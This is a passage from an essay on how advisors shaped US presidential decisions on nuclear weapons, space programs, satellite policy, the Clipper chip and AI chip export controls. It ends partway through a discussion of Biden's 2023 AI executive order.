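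Dennison's suggested advisors might have done that work, but they probably couldn't have stopped the program. All five commissioners agreed in their memorandum that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the United States, so an honest answer to Truman's question would have been yes. The Joint Chiefs, the Defense Department and most of McMahon's committee wanted the weapon, and by late January two of the three commissioners who had opposed it were wavering. Galison and Bernstein call the decision "virtually inevitable", given Truman's own inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson. Acheson had heard both sides from his own staff, with Kennan against the weapon and his successor, Paul Nitze, for it.

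Other advisors might have changed the terms. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of the decision, but about half also wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 percent wanted to try for an agreement, although most expected the attempt to fail, so an offer to Moscow was politically possible. A short delay might also have been safe. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen explosion and still caught up in time. Bundy found the technical argument convincing but thought that a president who had held back would have suffered severe political damage once the Soviets seemed to pull ahead.

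It is harder to say how far Truman was following his own preferences. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a 2025 book reviewed by S-USIH (2026), concludes that Truman may have been the century's "most important anti-nuclear president". According to another review, The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb*, the book attributes the decision to build the hydrogen bomb to domestic politics and fear of a Soviet lead. If Wellerstein is right, Truman approved a weapon he would rather not have built, which is good evidence for the view that outside events determined policy.

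The agencies' interests explain less of the conflict. According to Columbia News, *Super Bomb*, a 2019 book by Schilling and Ken Young, traces it to the distinct interests of the commission, the Pentagon, Congress and others. Institutional interests can explain why the Pentagon wanted the weapon, but not why five commissioners with the same job split three to two, or why Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi, who had supported work on the Super until September, opposed it in October.

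The decision also held when Vannevar Bush, who had organized wartime science, asked Acheson in 1952 to help postpone the first test. By then the program had too much support to delay, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device that November.

### The test ban and Eisenhower's two sets of scientists

The debate over banning nuclear tests is closer to an experiment, because two different groups of scientists advised President Eisenhower on the same question. It began in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and that spring Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the idea had some appeal. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reviewed it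 with other officials and advised against it, and Eisenhower accepted his advice.

Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1953 to 1958, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview with Admiral Lewis L. Strauss* (1971). He had a lot of control over which nuclear scientists the president met. In June 1957, when disarmament talks in London had made a test ban look possible, he took Teller, Lawrence and another weapons physicist, Mark Mills, to the White House. They told Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce "clean" weapons with very little fallout. Two days later Eisenhower repeated the argument to reporters. In August the United States offered to suspend tests for up to two years, but only as part of a package that would also have stopped the production of material for weapons. The Soviets rejected it.

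In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower's response included a new civilian space agency and a new source of scientific advice. In November he made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the first full-time science advisor to a president. He also moved an existing committee of outside scientists into the White House under Killian, as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its part-time members could now reach Eisenhower without going through Strauss or the Pentagon. They included Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both opposed the hydrogen bomb.

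The reason for Killian's appointment makes this a fairly good test of an advisor's influence. Eisenhower already knew and trusted him, because Killian had led a secret study of surprise attack in 1954 and 1955. But he appointed Killian to reassure the public and to speed up missile development and science education, not to get advice on a test ban.

Killian's committee disagreed with Strauss's scientists about whether the United States needed more tests to stay ahead, as Teller and Lawrence had argued, and whether cheating could be detected. In April 1958 the committee concluded that a halt would preserve an American lead, since the Soviets had more to learn from further testing. A panel under Bethe found that a network of monitoring stations, with some inspections, could detect most explosions other than small ones underground.

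Eisenhower's decisions then moved in the same direction. That April he proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect nuclear tests, without waiting for agreement on the rest of disarmament. The experts met in Geneva in July and August and agreed on a network of about 180 control posts. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were to begin. The Soviets stopped testing a few days after the negotiations began, and neither country tested again until September 1961.

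Strauss's departure at the end of June does little to explain Eisenhower's decision, because his successor, John McCone, also opposed a ban, as did most of the Pentagon. Eisenhower went ahead over the objections of the official who was supposed to advise him on nuclear weapons because he now had scientists to rely on instead.

Eisenhower still insisted on inspection, and he let the military complete a long series of tests before stopping. New evidence weakened the case for a ban. Underground explosions in 1958 were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had assumed, so the network could reliably identify only those above about 20 kilotons, rather than the 5 they had expected. Scientists who opposed a ban then calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity would muffle it. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed a treaty that left out the smaller underground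 tests. The two sides were getting closer when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and Eisenhower left office without an agreement.

### Whether the scientists persuaded Eisenhower

The historian Benjamin Greene gives the advisors a large role in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945–1963* (2007). He argues that Eisenhower got narrow technical advice while Strauss dominated the subject, and that Killian's committee gave Eisenhower the arguments he needed to pursue a ban.

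The rival view is that Eisenhower wanted a test ban all along. He had raised the idea of a moratorium in 1954, three years before Sputnik, and had offered a conditional one in August 1957. When Killian reported to him in April 1958, Eisenhower said that Teller, Lawrence and Mills had never fully convinced him. That remark is strong evidence if it is accurate, but he may have overstated his earlier doubts because he was about to reject their advice.

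The two readings are partly compatible. Eisenhower had been interested in a test ban since 1954, but testing continued for four more years, and the technical case against a ban was his officials' main means of holding him off. He probably would not have overruled the commission and the Pentagon on a technical subject without the support of scientists of comparable standing. If he had made Teller his science advisor, the halt would probably have come later or not at all. Killian himself may have mattered less than his circle, since George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who succeeded him in 1959, also supported a ban, as Rabi would have.

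Greene's reading explains only part of the timing. Dulles had changed his mind by March 1958, mainly because he thought testing was reducing support for the United States abroad. He proposed announcing a suspension, but Eisenhower declined for the time being after Strauss and the Pentagon objected. A week later the Soviets announced that they were stopping their tests, just after completing a large series. Public fear of fallout was also growing. Any science advisor would have faced pressure for a halt that summer, so Killian's committee probably did more to make the halt acceptable to Eisenhower than to put it on his agenda.

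### What the Senate allowed in 1963

President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, and his science advisor, Jerome Wiesner, agreed. The negotiations stalled over how many inspections each side could make. The Soviets offered two or three a year, while the United States lowered its demand from 20 to seven. Kennedy had little room to go lower, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and many of them thought the Soviets would cheat by testing underground.

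In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without inspectors. The treaty allowed underground tests, but the Joint Chiefs still made their support depend on four promises, including an active program of underground tests and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. Teller testified against the treaty, and Killian and Kistiakowsky supported it. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

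Under the fourth question of the replacement test, the result survived well but in a reduced form. The treaty largely ended the fallout that had started the debate, but it didn't stop the development of new weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Advisors who had wanted a complete ban helped to get a partial one. The ban fell short of complete mostly because of the Senate and the Soviet position on inspections.

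### Reagan and missile defense

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan ended a televised speech about the defense budget by asking scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He proposed research on a defense that could destroy missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. Very few people in his government knew about the proposal in advance.

The immediate origin was a meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 11 February. Congress was resisting the MX, a large new land-based missile, and Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security advisor, was looking for another way to compete with the Soviets. The chiefs recommended more work on defenses. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, argued that protecting Americans would be better than avenging them. McFarlane drew Reagan's attention to this, and Reagan asked each of the chiefs whether he agreed. In his diary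 that night, Reagan imagined a public appeal to scientists for a defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The chiefs had meant something more modest, and later said they had not expected a speech.

McFarlane and a handful of aides then wrote the passage in secret. Science advisor George Keyworth, Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger learned of it only days before the broadcast. Scientists who had reviewed the technology for Keyworth had been doubtful about it, but he helped with the draft and became one of the program's strongest defenders. Shultz objected that the technology didn't exist and got some of the wording changed. Weinberger was at a NATO meeting in Europe, and his aides tried to have the passage postponed, but Reagan kept it in the speech.

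Teller's role is easy to exaggerate. He had recommended Keyworth for the job, and in September 1982 he asked Reagan in person to fund a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which he thought could destroy missiles in space. Reagan was interested, and the meeting probably strengthened his belief that a defense was possible. But Reagan wanted a non-nuclear defense, and Teller had no hand in the speech.

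Reagan's interest was also much older than McFarlane's plan. As governor of California, he had heard Teller talk about missile defense at the Livermore laboratory in 1967. In July 1979 he visited the command center at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and asked what the country could do about a single incoming missile. He was told it could only track the missile. Martin Anderson, the aide who went with him, wrote a memo proposing a defense, but others in the campaign thought it too controversial. Reagan's advisors therefore kept the idea out of his main speeches for more than three years, until McFarlane found a use for it.

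Historians disagree about which of these facts matters more. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces the program to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Frances FitzGerald's *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) gives more weight to McFarlane and to the politics of the time, including the popularity of the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals and the trouble facing the MX.

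The best evidence for Lettow's account is that Reagan's view of the program later prevailed over McFarlane's. McFarlane, who had left the White House by the time of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, had hoped to trade the program for cuts in Soviet missiles. At the summit Reagan had the chance to make such a deal on an enormous scale, but he refused because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to confine the research to the laboratory.

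A different deputy national security advisor might well have left the passage out of that speech, as Shultz and Weinberger would have. So McFarlane probably determined the timing and the secrecy. The secrecy mattered because a normal review would have given the departments weeks to weaken the proposal. Reagan would probably have returned to the idea anyway, though perhaps as an increase in research that few people noticed.

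The Strategic Defense Initiative, as the program became known, got its own Pentagon office in 1984 and had cost about $30 billion by 1993. Congress gave it less than Reagan asked for, and senators resisted his administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses so that it allowed more testing. Teller's laser never worked as he had promised. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least ten more years of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. President Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, renamed the office in 1993 and concentrated on shorter-range missiles. The United States now has a few dozen interceptors against a small attack, such as one from North Korea, but it never built the shield Reagan described.

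### The three cases side by side

No advisor in these cases clearly turned a president against a goal he already held. Eisenhower and Reagan each had a goal before the decisive advice reached them, and Killian and McFarlane helped them achieve it at a particular time and in a particular form. Truman seems to have been the most constrained of the three. If Wellerstein is right, events and Congress moved him further from his own preferences than any advisor did.

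Rank was a poor predictor of influence. In 1949 a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission and every member present at its scientific committee's meeting opposed the hydrogen bomb, but they failed to persuade Truman. In 1983 neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense could stop the missile defence passage that a deputy on the White House staff had written for Reagan's speech. Strauss was more successful from 1954 to 1957, perhaps partly because he was defending the status quo. Nuclear tests would continue unless the president stopped them, so Strauss only had to raise enough doubt to make Eisenhower hesitate, whereas the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had to persuade Truman to refuse something that Congress was demanding.

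The test ban is the strongest evidence that advisors steer policy, and it suggests how they do it. Eisenhower already cared about fallout and the arms race. Killian's committee removed a technical objection that he wasn't qualified to judge, and it had enough standing to do so when the commission and the Pentagon disagreed. Reagan had no such independent committee. President Nixon had abolished Killian's in 1973, after some of its members publicly opposed his plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner, and Keyworth's advisory council reported to Keyworth. Nobody consulted the council's skeptics before Reagan's 1983 speech, though they might not have changed his mind.

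## Space and communications decisions from Apollo to the Clipper chip

James Killian's scientists helped President Eisenhower stop nuclear tests in 1958. Jerome Wiesner, who held Killian's post under President Kennedy, doubted that sending people into space was worth the money, but in 1961 Kennedy decided to send them to the moon. People who think advisors steer policy expect them to have the most influence on new, technical subjects like nuclear testing and spaceflight. Three later decisions also concerned new technology: President Nixon's approval of the space shuttle, his administration's policy on communications satellites, and President Clinton's plan to give police access to encrypted phone calls.

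### Apollo, 1961

NASA had wanted to go to the moon since 1959. John Logsdon's *Project Apollo* describes how George Low, who ran human spaceflight at the agency, lobbied a planning committee until it made a landing the long-range goal. Eisenhower refused to pay for it. A panel of his science advisors had estimated that a landing would cost $26 to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the first stage of the project.

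Wiesner chaired a committee on space for Kennedy before the inauguration. In its *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space*, the Wiesner Committee (1961) accepted that people would eventually explore space, but thought exploration had to rely on unmanned vehicles for the time being. The committee also listed national prestige first among the reasons for having a space program, the argument that later defeated Wiesner.

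In March 1961 NASA asked Kennedy for 30 percent more than Eisenhower had proposed. Kennedy approved extra money for larger rockets but none for the Apollo spacecraft, and planned to return to the question at the end of the year. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, had told the budget director, David Bell, that Kennedy would have to face it sooner, saying, "Events will force this" (Garber, *Multiple Means to an End*).

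On 12 April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Two days later Kennedy discussed a response with Bell, Wiesner, Dryden and two others, and let the journalist Hugh Sidey sit in. Dryden thought that catching up might cost $40 billion. According to Sidey's recollections in The Space Review's *Present at the creation*, Bell was the most pessimistic person there, and Wiesner slumped in his chair and took no position. Wiesner also asked for three more months to finish a review of rockets.

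On 17 April Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to survey the space program and look for a project "which promises dramatic results in which we could win".

Johnson had wanted a bigger space program since Sputnik, and he consulted people who agreed with him. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket team, gave him the most useful technical argument. A Moon landing needed a rocket about ten times as capable as the ones the Soviets had, so the Soviets would also have to develop a new one, and von Braun thought the United States had an excellent chance of getting there first. Johnson also sounded out senators and businessmen. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* describes him asking doubters whether they want to be "a second-rate nation".

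On 8 May NASA Administrator James Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara signed a report recommending a Moon landing before the end of the decade, mainly for prestige. Johnson gave it to Kennedy the same day without changes. Kennedy approved it and announced the goal to Congress on 25 May. Congress added $549 million to NASA's budget with little opposition.

Bell and the economist Walter Heller had told Kennedy that the money would do more good elsewhere, according to *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970). Neither their advice nor Wiesner's doubts prevailed, although Kennedy shared some of those doubts. In *Space Plans Reviewed* (Logsdon, 2010), Wiesner recalls that Kennedy asked him to find an alternative. Kennedy would have preferred a scientific spectacle on earth, such as desalting the ocean, but neither man could think of one that also suggested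 military power. Wiesner thought a president who was "a different kind of man" might have let the Russians be first.

Kennedy also had the option of cooperating with the Soviet Union in space. In May, while he was approving the Apollo plan, his brother Robert and Secretary of State Dean Rusk were asking Soviet officials about it, but nothing came of it. Garber takes this as evidence that Kennedy cared about the contest with the Soviet Union and not much about space.

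Johnson's role is the hardest to judge with the replacement test. He ran the review as chairman of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen had been willing to abolish. Without the council, Kennedy might have given the review to Wiesner, who would have taken longer and perhaps recommended larger rockets first. But Kennedy asked for a race the United States could win, and von Braun would have given anyone the same answer. Johnson was also a known enthusiast for space, so Kennedy largely determined the recommendation by choosing him.

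Historians disagree about when Kennedy decided to go to the moon. Logsdon wrote in 1970 that Kennedy seemed to have decided by 14 April to try to win some firsts in space, in which case Johnson probably had little influence on that decision. The Space Review argues that Kennedy had clearly not decided on a moon landing before the Bay of Pigs. Both could be right if he first decided to compete and only later decided how. National security advisor McGeorge Bundy thought a success in Cuba might have led Kennedy to delay "a little longer".

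Webb probably had the clearest effect on the terms of the Moon landing commitment. NASA first estimated that it could attempt a landing in 1967, but Webb suggested promising one only by the end of the decade, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, so NASA would have missed the earlier date by about two years. Another administrator might have asked for the same margin, since other NASA leaders were also wary of a strict deadline.

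Wiesner lost again in 1962, on a more technical question. NASA had decided that a small landing craft would separate from the main spacecraft in orbit around the moon and rejoin it after the landing. Wiesner and his staff opposed this, but NASA kept its plan. Unlike Killian, Wiesner was advising a president against something the president already wanted to do.

### The space shuttle, 1971 to 1972

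After the moon landings NASA wanted to build a reusable spaceplane, the shuttle. In May 1971 the budget office proposed holding NASA's budget to $3.2 billion a year for five years. Low, by then NASA's second-in-command, offered to keep shuttle spending below $1 billion a year. That would pay for the orbiter, the part that carries the crew and cargo, but not for a reusable booster to launch it. NASA settled on an orbiter with a throwaway fuel tank and cheaper boosters. The budget office had therefore determined much of the design before Nixon decided whether to build the shuttle.

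Its tentative plans for the next budget were harsher. Officials were considering canceling the last two Apollo flights and eliminating or sharply reducing the shuttle. Caspar Weinberger, then the deputy budget director and later Reagan's defense secretary, objected in *Future of NASA*, a memo to Nixon dated 12 August (Weinberger 1971). He argued that NASA was a target only because it belonged to the small part of the budget that officials could easily cut, and that canceling the flights would strengthen a belief "that our best years are behind us". He offered to find savings elsewhere to keep NASA at $3.3 to $3.4 billion, $400 to $500 million more than planned.

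Nixon handwrote "I agree with Cap [Weinberger]" on the memo. On 13 September his staff told the budget office that he had approved Weinberger's plan.

Weinberger asked Nixon to spend more even though he was deputy budget director, so his job did not determine his opinion. He does well on the second question of the replacement test, because the next person in the job might well have forwarded the staff's proposed cuts. NASA's 1973 budget was also about $3.4 billion, as he had proposed. But in the same memo he had praised NERVA, a nuclear-powered rocket, and Nixon's administration ended that program in early 1973.

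Nixon's agreement left the shuttle's size undecided. Killian's old committee still had a shuttle panel, led by Alexander Flax, which was advising the White House on cheaper alternatives, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*. Most of the panel doubted that the shuttle could succeed without a lasting national commitment like the one that had sustained Apollo. In December budget officials pressed for an orbiter with a cargo bay about 10 feet wide and 30 feet long. NASA wanted 15 by 60 feet, more than four times the volume, partly because it needed the Air Force's support and the Air Force had large satellites to launch.

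On 29 December NASA (1971) sent Weinberger a letter, addressed "Dear Cap", that called the full-size shuttle still the "best buy" but recommended a smaller bay of 14 by 45 feet because money was short. Five days later George Shultz, the budget director, decided NASA should build the full-size version after all. National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history by T. A. Heppenheimer, describes Nixon as slow to commit to new technology, but he accepted the shuttle when Shultz urged him to. He announced it on 5 January 1972.

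Weinberger and Shultz probably did change this decision, since their own staff were arguing for the alternative and Nixon had no strong view about cargo bays. Their recommendation also helped him politically. John Ehrlichman, his domestic policy advisor, later said that aerospace jobs in closely fought states made the space program more important than its budget suggested. Other budget officials might have saved less of the program, but it seems unlikely that Nixon would have ended human spaceflight in a year when he was up for re-election.

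The shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011. It never became the cheap replacement for throwaway rockets that NASA had promised in *Space Shuttle* in 1972, partly because the agency had accepted a design that cost less to develop but more to fly. So although the budget office lost the argument about size, its spending limit had a lasting effect.

### Domestic satellites, 1969 to 1972

By the late 1960s, companies could have relayed television and phone calls across the United States by satellite, but none had permission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator that doesn't take orders from the president, had been studying the question since 1966. People in the industry expected the job to go to Comsat, a company that Congress had created to run international satellites. In 1968 a task force under President Johnson recommended a trial system with Comsat in charge, and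 by the summer of 1969 the FCC was close to approving something similar.

Clay Whitehead, a 30-year-old with a doctorate from MIT, was on the staff of Peter Flanigan, the Nixon assistant responsible for telecommunications. The White House asked the FCC to wait for the White House to do its own review. That August Whitehead (1969) wrote to the presidents of AT&T and Comsat to ask for their views and included a list of questions about competition and regulation. In December he sent a draft policy to the attorney general and the postmaster general, expecting to release it the following week.

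The Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP), which planned for wars and disasters, raised reservations in a memo. The Office of Science and Technology, the president's science staff, replied in *Comments on OEP Memorandum of January 9, 1970* (1970) that the technical reservations appeared to be "of little consequence". On 23 January 1970, Flanigan sent the FCC's new chairman, Dean Burch, a memo recommending that any company with the money and technical ability be free to launch its own satellite system.

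This was only advice, and it took several FCC decisions to put it into effect. In March 1970 the commission invited anyone to apply, without promising to accept every application. Western Union, RCA, Hughes Aircraft, AT&T and others applied. In March 1972 the FCC's staff proposed making companies with similar technology combine, which would have left far fewer competitors. Whitehead, by then the first director of the Office of Telecommunications Policy, a new White House office, was still pushing for open entry. On 16 June the FCC (1972) rejected the staff's plan, saying it was "unwise to attempt to select or prescribe one system".

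The FCC adopted its 1972 order by four votes to three. The order lists the dissenters as Burch, Charlotte Reid and Richard Wiley, all of whom Nixon had appointed, so his choice of commissioners doesn't explain the result. The three may still have supported open entry and objected only to the conditions the order put on AT&T and Comsat. Western Union launched the first American domestic satellite in 1974. HBO began sending programs to cable companies by satellite the next year, and by then several businesses had a reason to oppose a return to a single supplier.

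Among these decisions, Whitehead is the best example of an advisor who changed the instrument a government used. The alternative was well developed, his predecessors had favored it, and the outcome moved toward his position soon after he arrived and stayed there. Two facts count against giving him all the credit. A Republican president was likely to have aides who preferred competition, and companies such as Hughes and RCA wanted to enter the market and had their own lobbyists. *Domestic Communications Satellites*, an article published in Radical Software at the time, complained that the policy handed the field to the country's largest communications and aerospace firms with almost no regulation. Without Whitehead, the FCC would probably have started with Comsat in 1969 or 1970, and it's hard to say how long Comsat could have kept competitors out.

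### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In the early 1990s AT&T was preparing to sell a device that scrambled phone calls so well that police with a warrant could record them but not understand them. According to *Nervous System* (Kalat, 2019), an NSA official named Brooks planned for the agency to offer the public an alternative, a chip later called Clipper that would scramble calls more securely than anything on the market. The government would keep a copy of the key to every chip.

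To reassure people who distrusted the government, Brooks wanted to split each key between two agencies, one in the Treasury and one in the Commerce Department. Suppose a chip's key were 1011. One agency might hold 0110 and the other 1101. Writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match gives 1011. Either number alone gives no information about the key, because the other could be anything. Real keys had 80 digits. The phone also sent a short block of data with each call to identify the chip, so police with legal authority knew which key to ask for.

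Clinton's White House announced the Clipper chip plan on 16 April 1993, twelve weeks after he took office. It became a federal standard in February 1994, with Vice President Al Gore's support, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Private companies didn't have to use it, but the administration hoped government purchases would make it common and restrictions on exporting other strong encryption would push manufacturers toward it.

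Almost everyone outside the government who took an interest opposed the standard. The Commerce Department received more than 300 comments on it, of which two were favorable. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes the main objections. Criminals were unlikely to choose a phone that the government had announced it could tap. The encryption method was secret, so nobody outside the NSA could check it. Manufacturers would have to buy special chips just as ordinary computers were becoming able to do the encryption in software.

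Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T, the only company to build a product around the chip. In 1994 he found that a user could keep the scrambling but block police access. The chip checked the identifying block with a code only 16 binary digits long, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. According to Crypto Museum, other programmers released free software, such as Nautilus and PGPfone, that scrambled calls without giving the government a key.

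Foreign buyers had even less reason to want a phone that American agencies could unlock. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* compares four explanations for why the policy failed: the spread of knowledge about encryption, lawsuits, conflict with Congress, and industry's fear of losing sales abroad. It gives most weight to lost sales. Earlier researchers, Pednekar-Magal and Shields, thought the White House gave up because Congress would otherwise have ended the plan by law. These explanations overlap, since software companies worried about exports were among those lobbying Congress. By 1996 the Clipper proposal was dead, according to EFF, a digital rights group that had fought it. The administration tried other schemes for access to keys for several more years and relaxed its export rules in 2000.

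Clinton's aides could have handled Clipper better. In 1961, Johnson had spent weeks finding out which senators and companies would support a moon landing. Kalat notes that the new Clinton administration hadn't recruited influential supporters for Clipper. But better preparation wouldn't have made customers in Germany or Japan want the chip. Different aides would probably have received the same plan, because the NSA had been working on it before Clinton was elected. Their choice was whether to adopt it, and an aide who had consulted the phone and software companies first might have advised waiting.

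### Conditions that favored or defeated advisors

| Decision | Salience | Cost to the government | Need for Congress | Organized opposition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Very high after Gagarin's flight | About $23 billion | Money every year | Weak in 1961 and mostly inside the government | Landing in 1969; the skeptical science advisor lost |
| Space shuttle | Moderate | About $5.5 billion planned | Money every year | Budget office staff, some senators | Two budget officials saved it; NASA built it at full size |
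| Domestic satellites | Low | Almost nothing | None | Comsat, against companies that wanted to enter | A White House aide's plan became FCC policy and lasted |
| Clipper chip | High among companies and computer users | Small | No new law, but Congress threatened to intervene | Industry, researchers and privacy groups together | One product; dead by 1996 |

New technology may have made a president easier for his advisors to persuade, as it seems to have done with Nixon and the shuttle, but it didn't help them win over the other people whose cooperation a policy needed. Whitehead needed four votes at the FCC and a few companies that already wanted to launch satellites. Clinton's aides needed the cooperation of manufacturers and their customers around the world, and some of those customers understood encryption as well as the government did.

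The results track organized opposition more closely than any of the other conditions. The satellite policy and Clipper both cost the government little and needed no new law, but the satellite policy lasted and Clipper collapsed. Apollo and the shuttle needed money from Congress every year and got it. Public attention seems to matter differently, because it brings in the president. Kennedy himself looked for a moon program after Gagarin's flight, and his advisors mostly worked out whether and how to do it. Few voters had an opinion about domestic satellites in 1970, so a junior aide could do much of the work on that policy.

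AI policy is less like the satellite case now that so many companies lobby on it. Voluntary testing of frontier models depends on developers' consent, much as the Clipper chip depended on manufacturers' consent. An advisor in 2026 can still get a president to sign something, but is more likely to need allies outside the White House for it to work.

This is only a rough guide, because the cases weren't chosen at random. Whitehead's memo is well known because the FCC adopted it, and few historians would have studied an aide whose equally clever plan went nowhere. Logsdon had similar trouble generalizing from Apollo. In 1970 he listed four conditions for repeating such a decision: a goal that experts know is feasible, enough earlier debate to show who supports it, a crisis or other occasion to act, and leaders with the skill to use it. There had been very little public debate about Clipper when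 Clinton announced it, so the second condition looks useful. But Logsdon later said he had been wrong to think that the Apollo decision could be generalized to other great national projects.

Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of salience, cost, the need for Congress and opposition. Even if each condition could be only high or low, they would combine in 16 ways, and two examples of each combination would take 32 decisions. A fair sample would be drawn at random from a list of every proposal on a new technology that reached White House staff in some period, including those they dropped. Some evidence of failed proposals survives, such as the unissued executive orders that Rudalevige found. Researchers would then score the conditions without knowing how each case ended. They would also need a matching sample from older fields such as taxes or farming to test whether advisors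 have more influence over new technology than over other policy.

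## AI decisions under Biden and in Trump's first year back

Nearly all the evidence about AI decisions since 2022 comes from interviews, many of them anonymous, so the replacement test gives less certain answers here than it does for Truman or Eisenhower. But this period also offers a better comparison than any in the older cases. Biden's and Trump's officials argued over almost the same question, whether to deny China advanced American chips or keep it dependent on them, and within three years the two presidents had answered it differently.

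### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a license, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips. It also limited the help that American citizens and green card holders could give Chinese chipmakers. This limit drew much of the early attention, according to *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022).

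Trump's first administration had laid much of the groundwork for Biden's chip export controls. In 2019 it barred American companies from selling to the Chinese firm Huawei without a license, but many companies argued that the ban didn't cover goods they shipped from factories abroad. In 2020 officials responded with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. It let them stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from supplying Huawei with chips that had never been in the United States. They also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands not to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

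Most of the people who built on this knew each other. Jason Matheny ran the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, where Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan wrote reports urging tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire led research for a congressional commission that recommended export controls in 2021. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, all five had joined Biden's administration by 2021, and several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls. Chhabra ran the technology directorate of the National Security Council staff under National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan.

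The new staff had orders to work on chipmaking equipment during the transition, before Biden took office, so someone senior already wanted controls of some kind. The staff's main addition was to cover AI chips and to apply the foreign direct product rule, so that companies in other countries couldn't sell the chips to China either.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chhabra's team favored restrictions because it expected AI capabilities to keep rising steeply with computing power, so that a small restriction early on would have large effects later. Sullivan also changed the goal from staying a couple of generations ahead of China in chips to keeping "as large of a lead as possible". If each generation of chips is three times as fast as the last, a steady two-generation lead means China can always buy chips one-ninth as fast as the best. If the limit stays fixed instead, China's chips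 fall to one twenty-seventh of the best speed after another generation and one eighty-first after two, unless China learns to make better chips itself.

The alternative had powerful supporters. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought a ban would speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way, although her department would have to write and enforce the rule. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, lobbied so hard that one National Security Council official called the effort a "scorched-earth campaign".

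Biden sided with Sullivan's staff but told them to "use a scalpel". They had a plan by late 2021, but the rule came out almost a year later. The Wire China reported that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment attributes the wait for a final decision to industry lobbying and arguments between departments. According to both accounts, China's military exercises after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that August made it easier to act. Officials also wanted to move before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip.

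Under the replacement test, Chhabra and his colleagues probably didn't determine the goal. Republicans in Congress wanted even tighter controls, and another technology director would very likely have supported some. Chhabra and his colleagues seem to have had more influence on how broad the controls were. The controls came out less than two months before ChatGPT. At that time, a speaker on CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* points out, the belief that more computing power would keep improving models was not widespread outside the AI companies. A director who didn't share that belief might have restricted equipment and military buyers but left ordinary AI chips on sale.

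A later dispute is further evidence that the terms depended on which officials won arguments inside the government. Nvidia had designed the A800 chip to fall just under the 2022 limits. When officials revised the limits in 2023, Raimondo's department proposed allowing a chip about as good as the A800, but the White House and the three other departments involved rejected the idea.

### Biden's executive order of October 2023

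Biden's main AI order was 111 pages long and assigned tasks to most of the government. Its most important provision for frontier models required any company training a model with more than 10^26 mathematical operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and its safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

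An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them can do about 10^19. To reach 10^26, they would have to run at full speed for 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. No company was known to have trained a model with that much computation when Biden signed the order, so the rule would apply to the next generation of models but not to existing ones.

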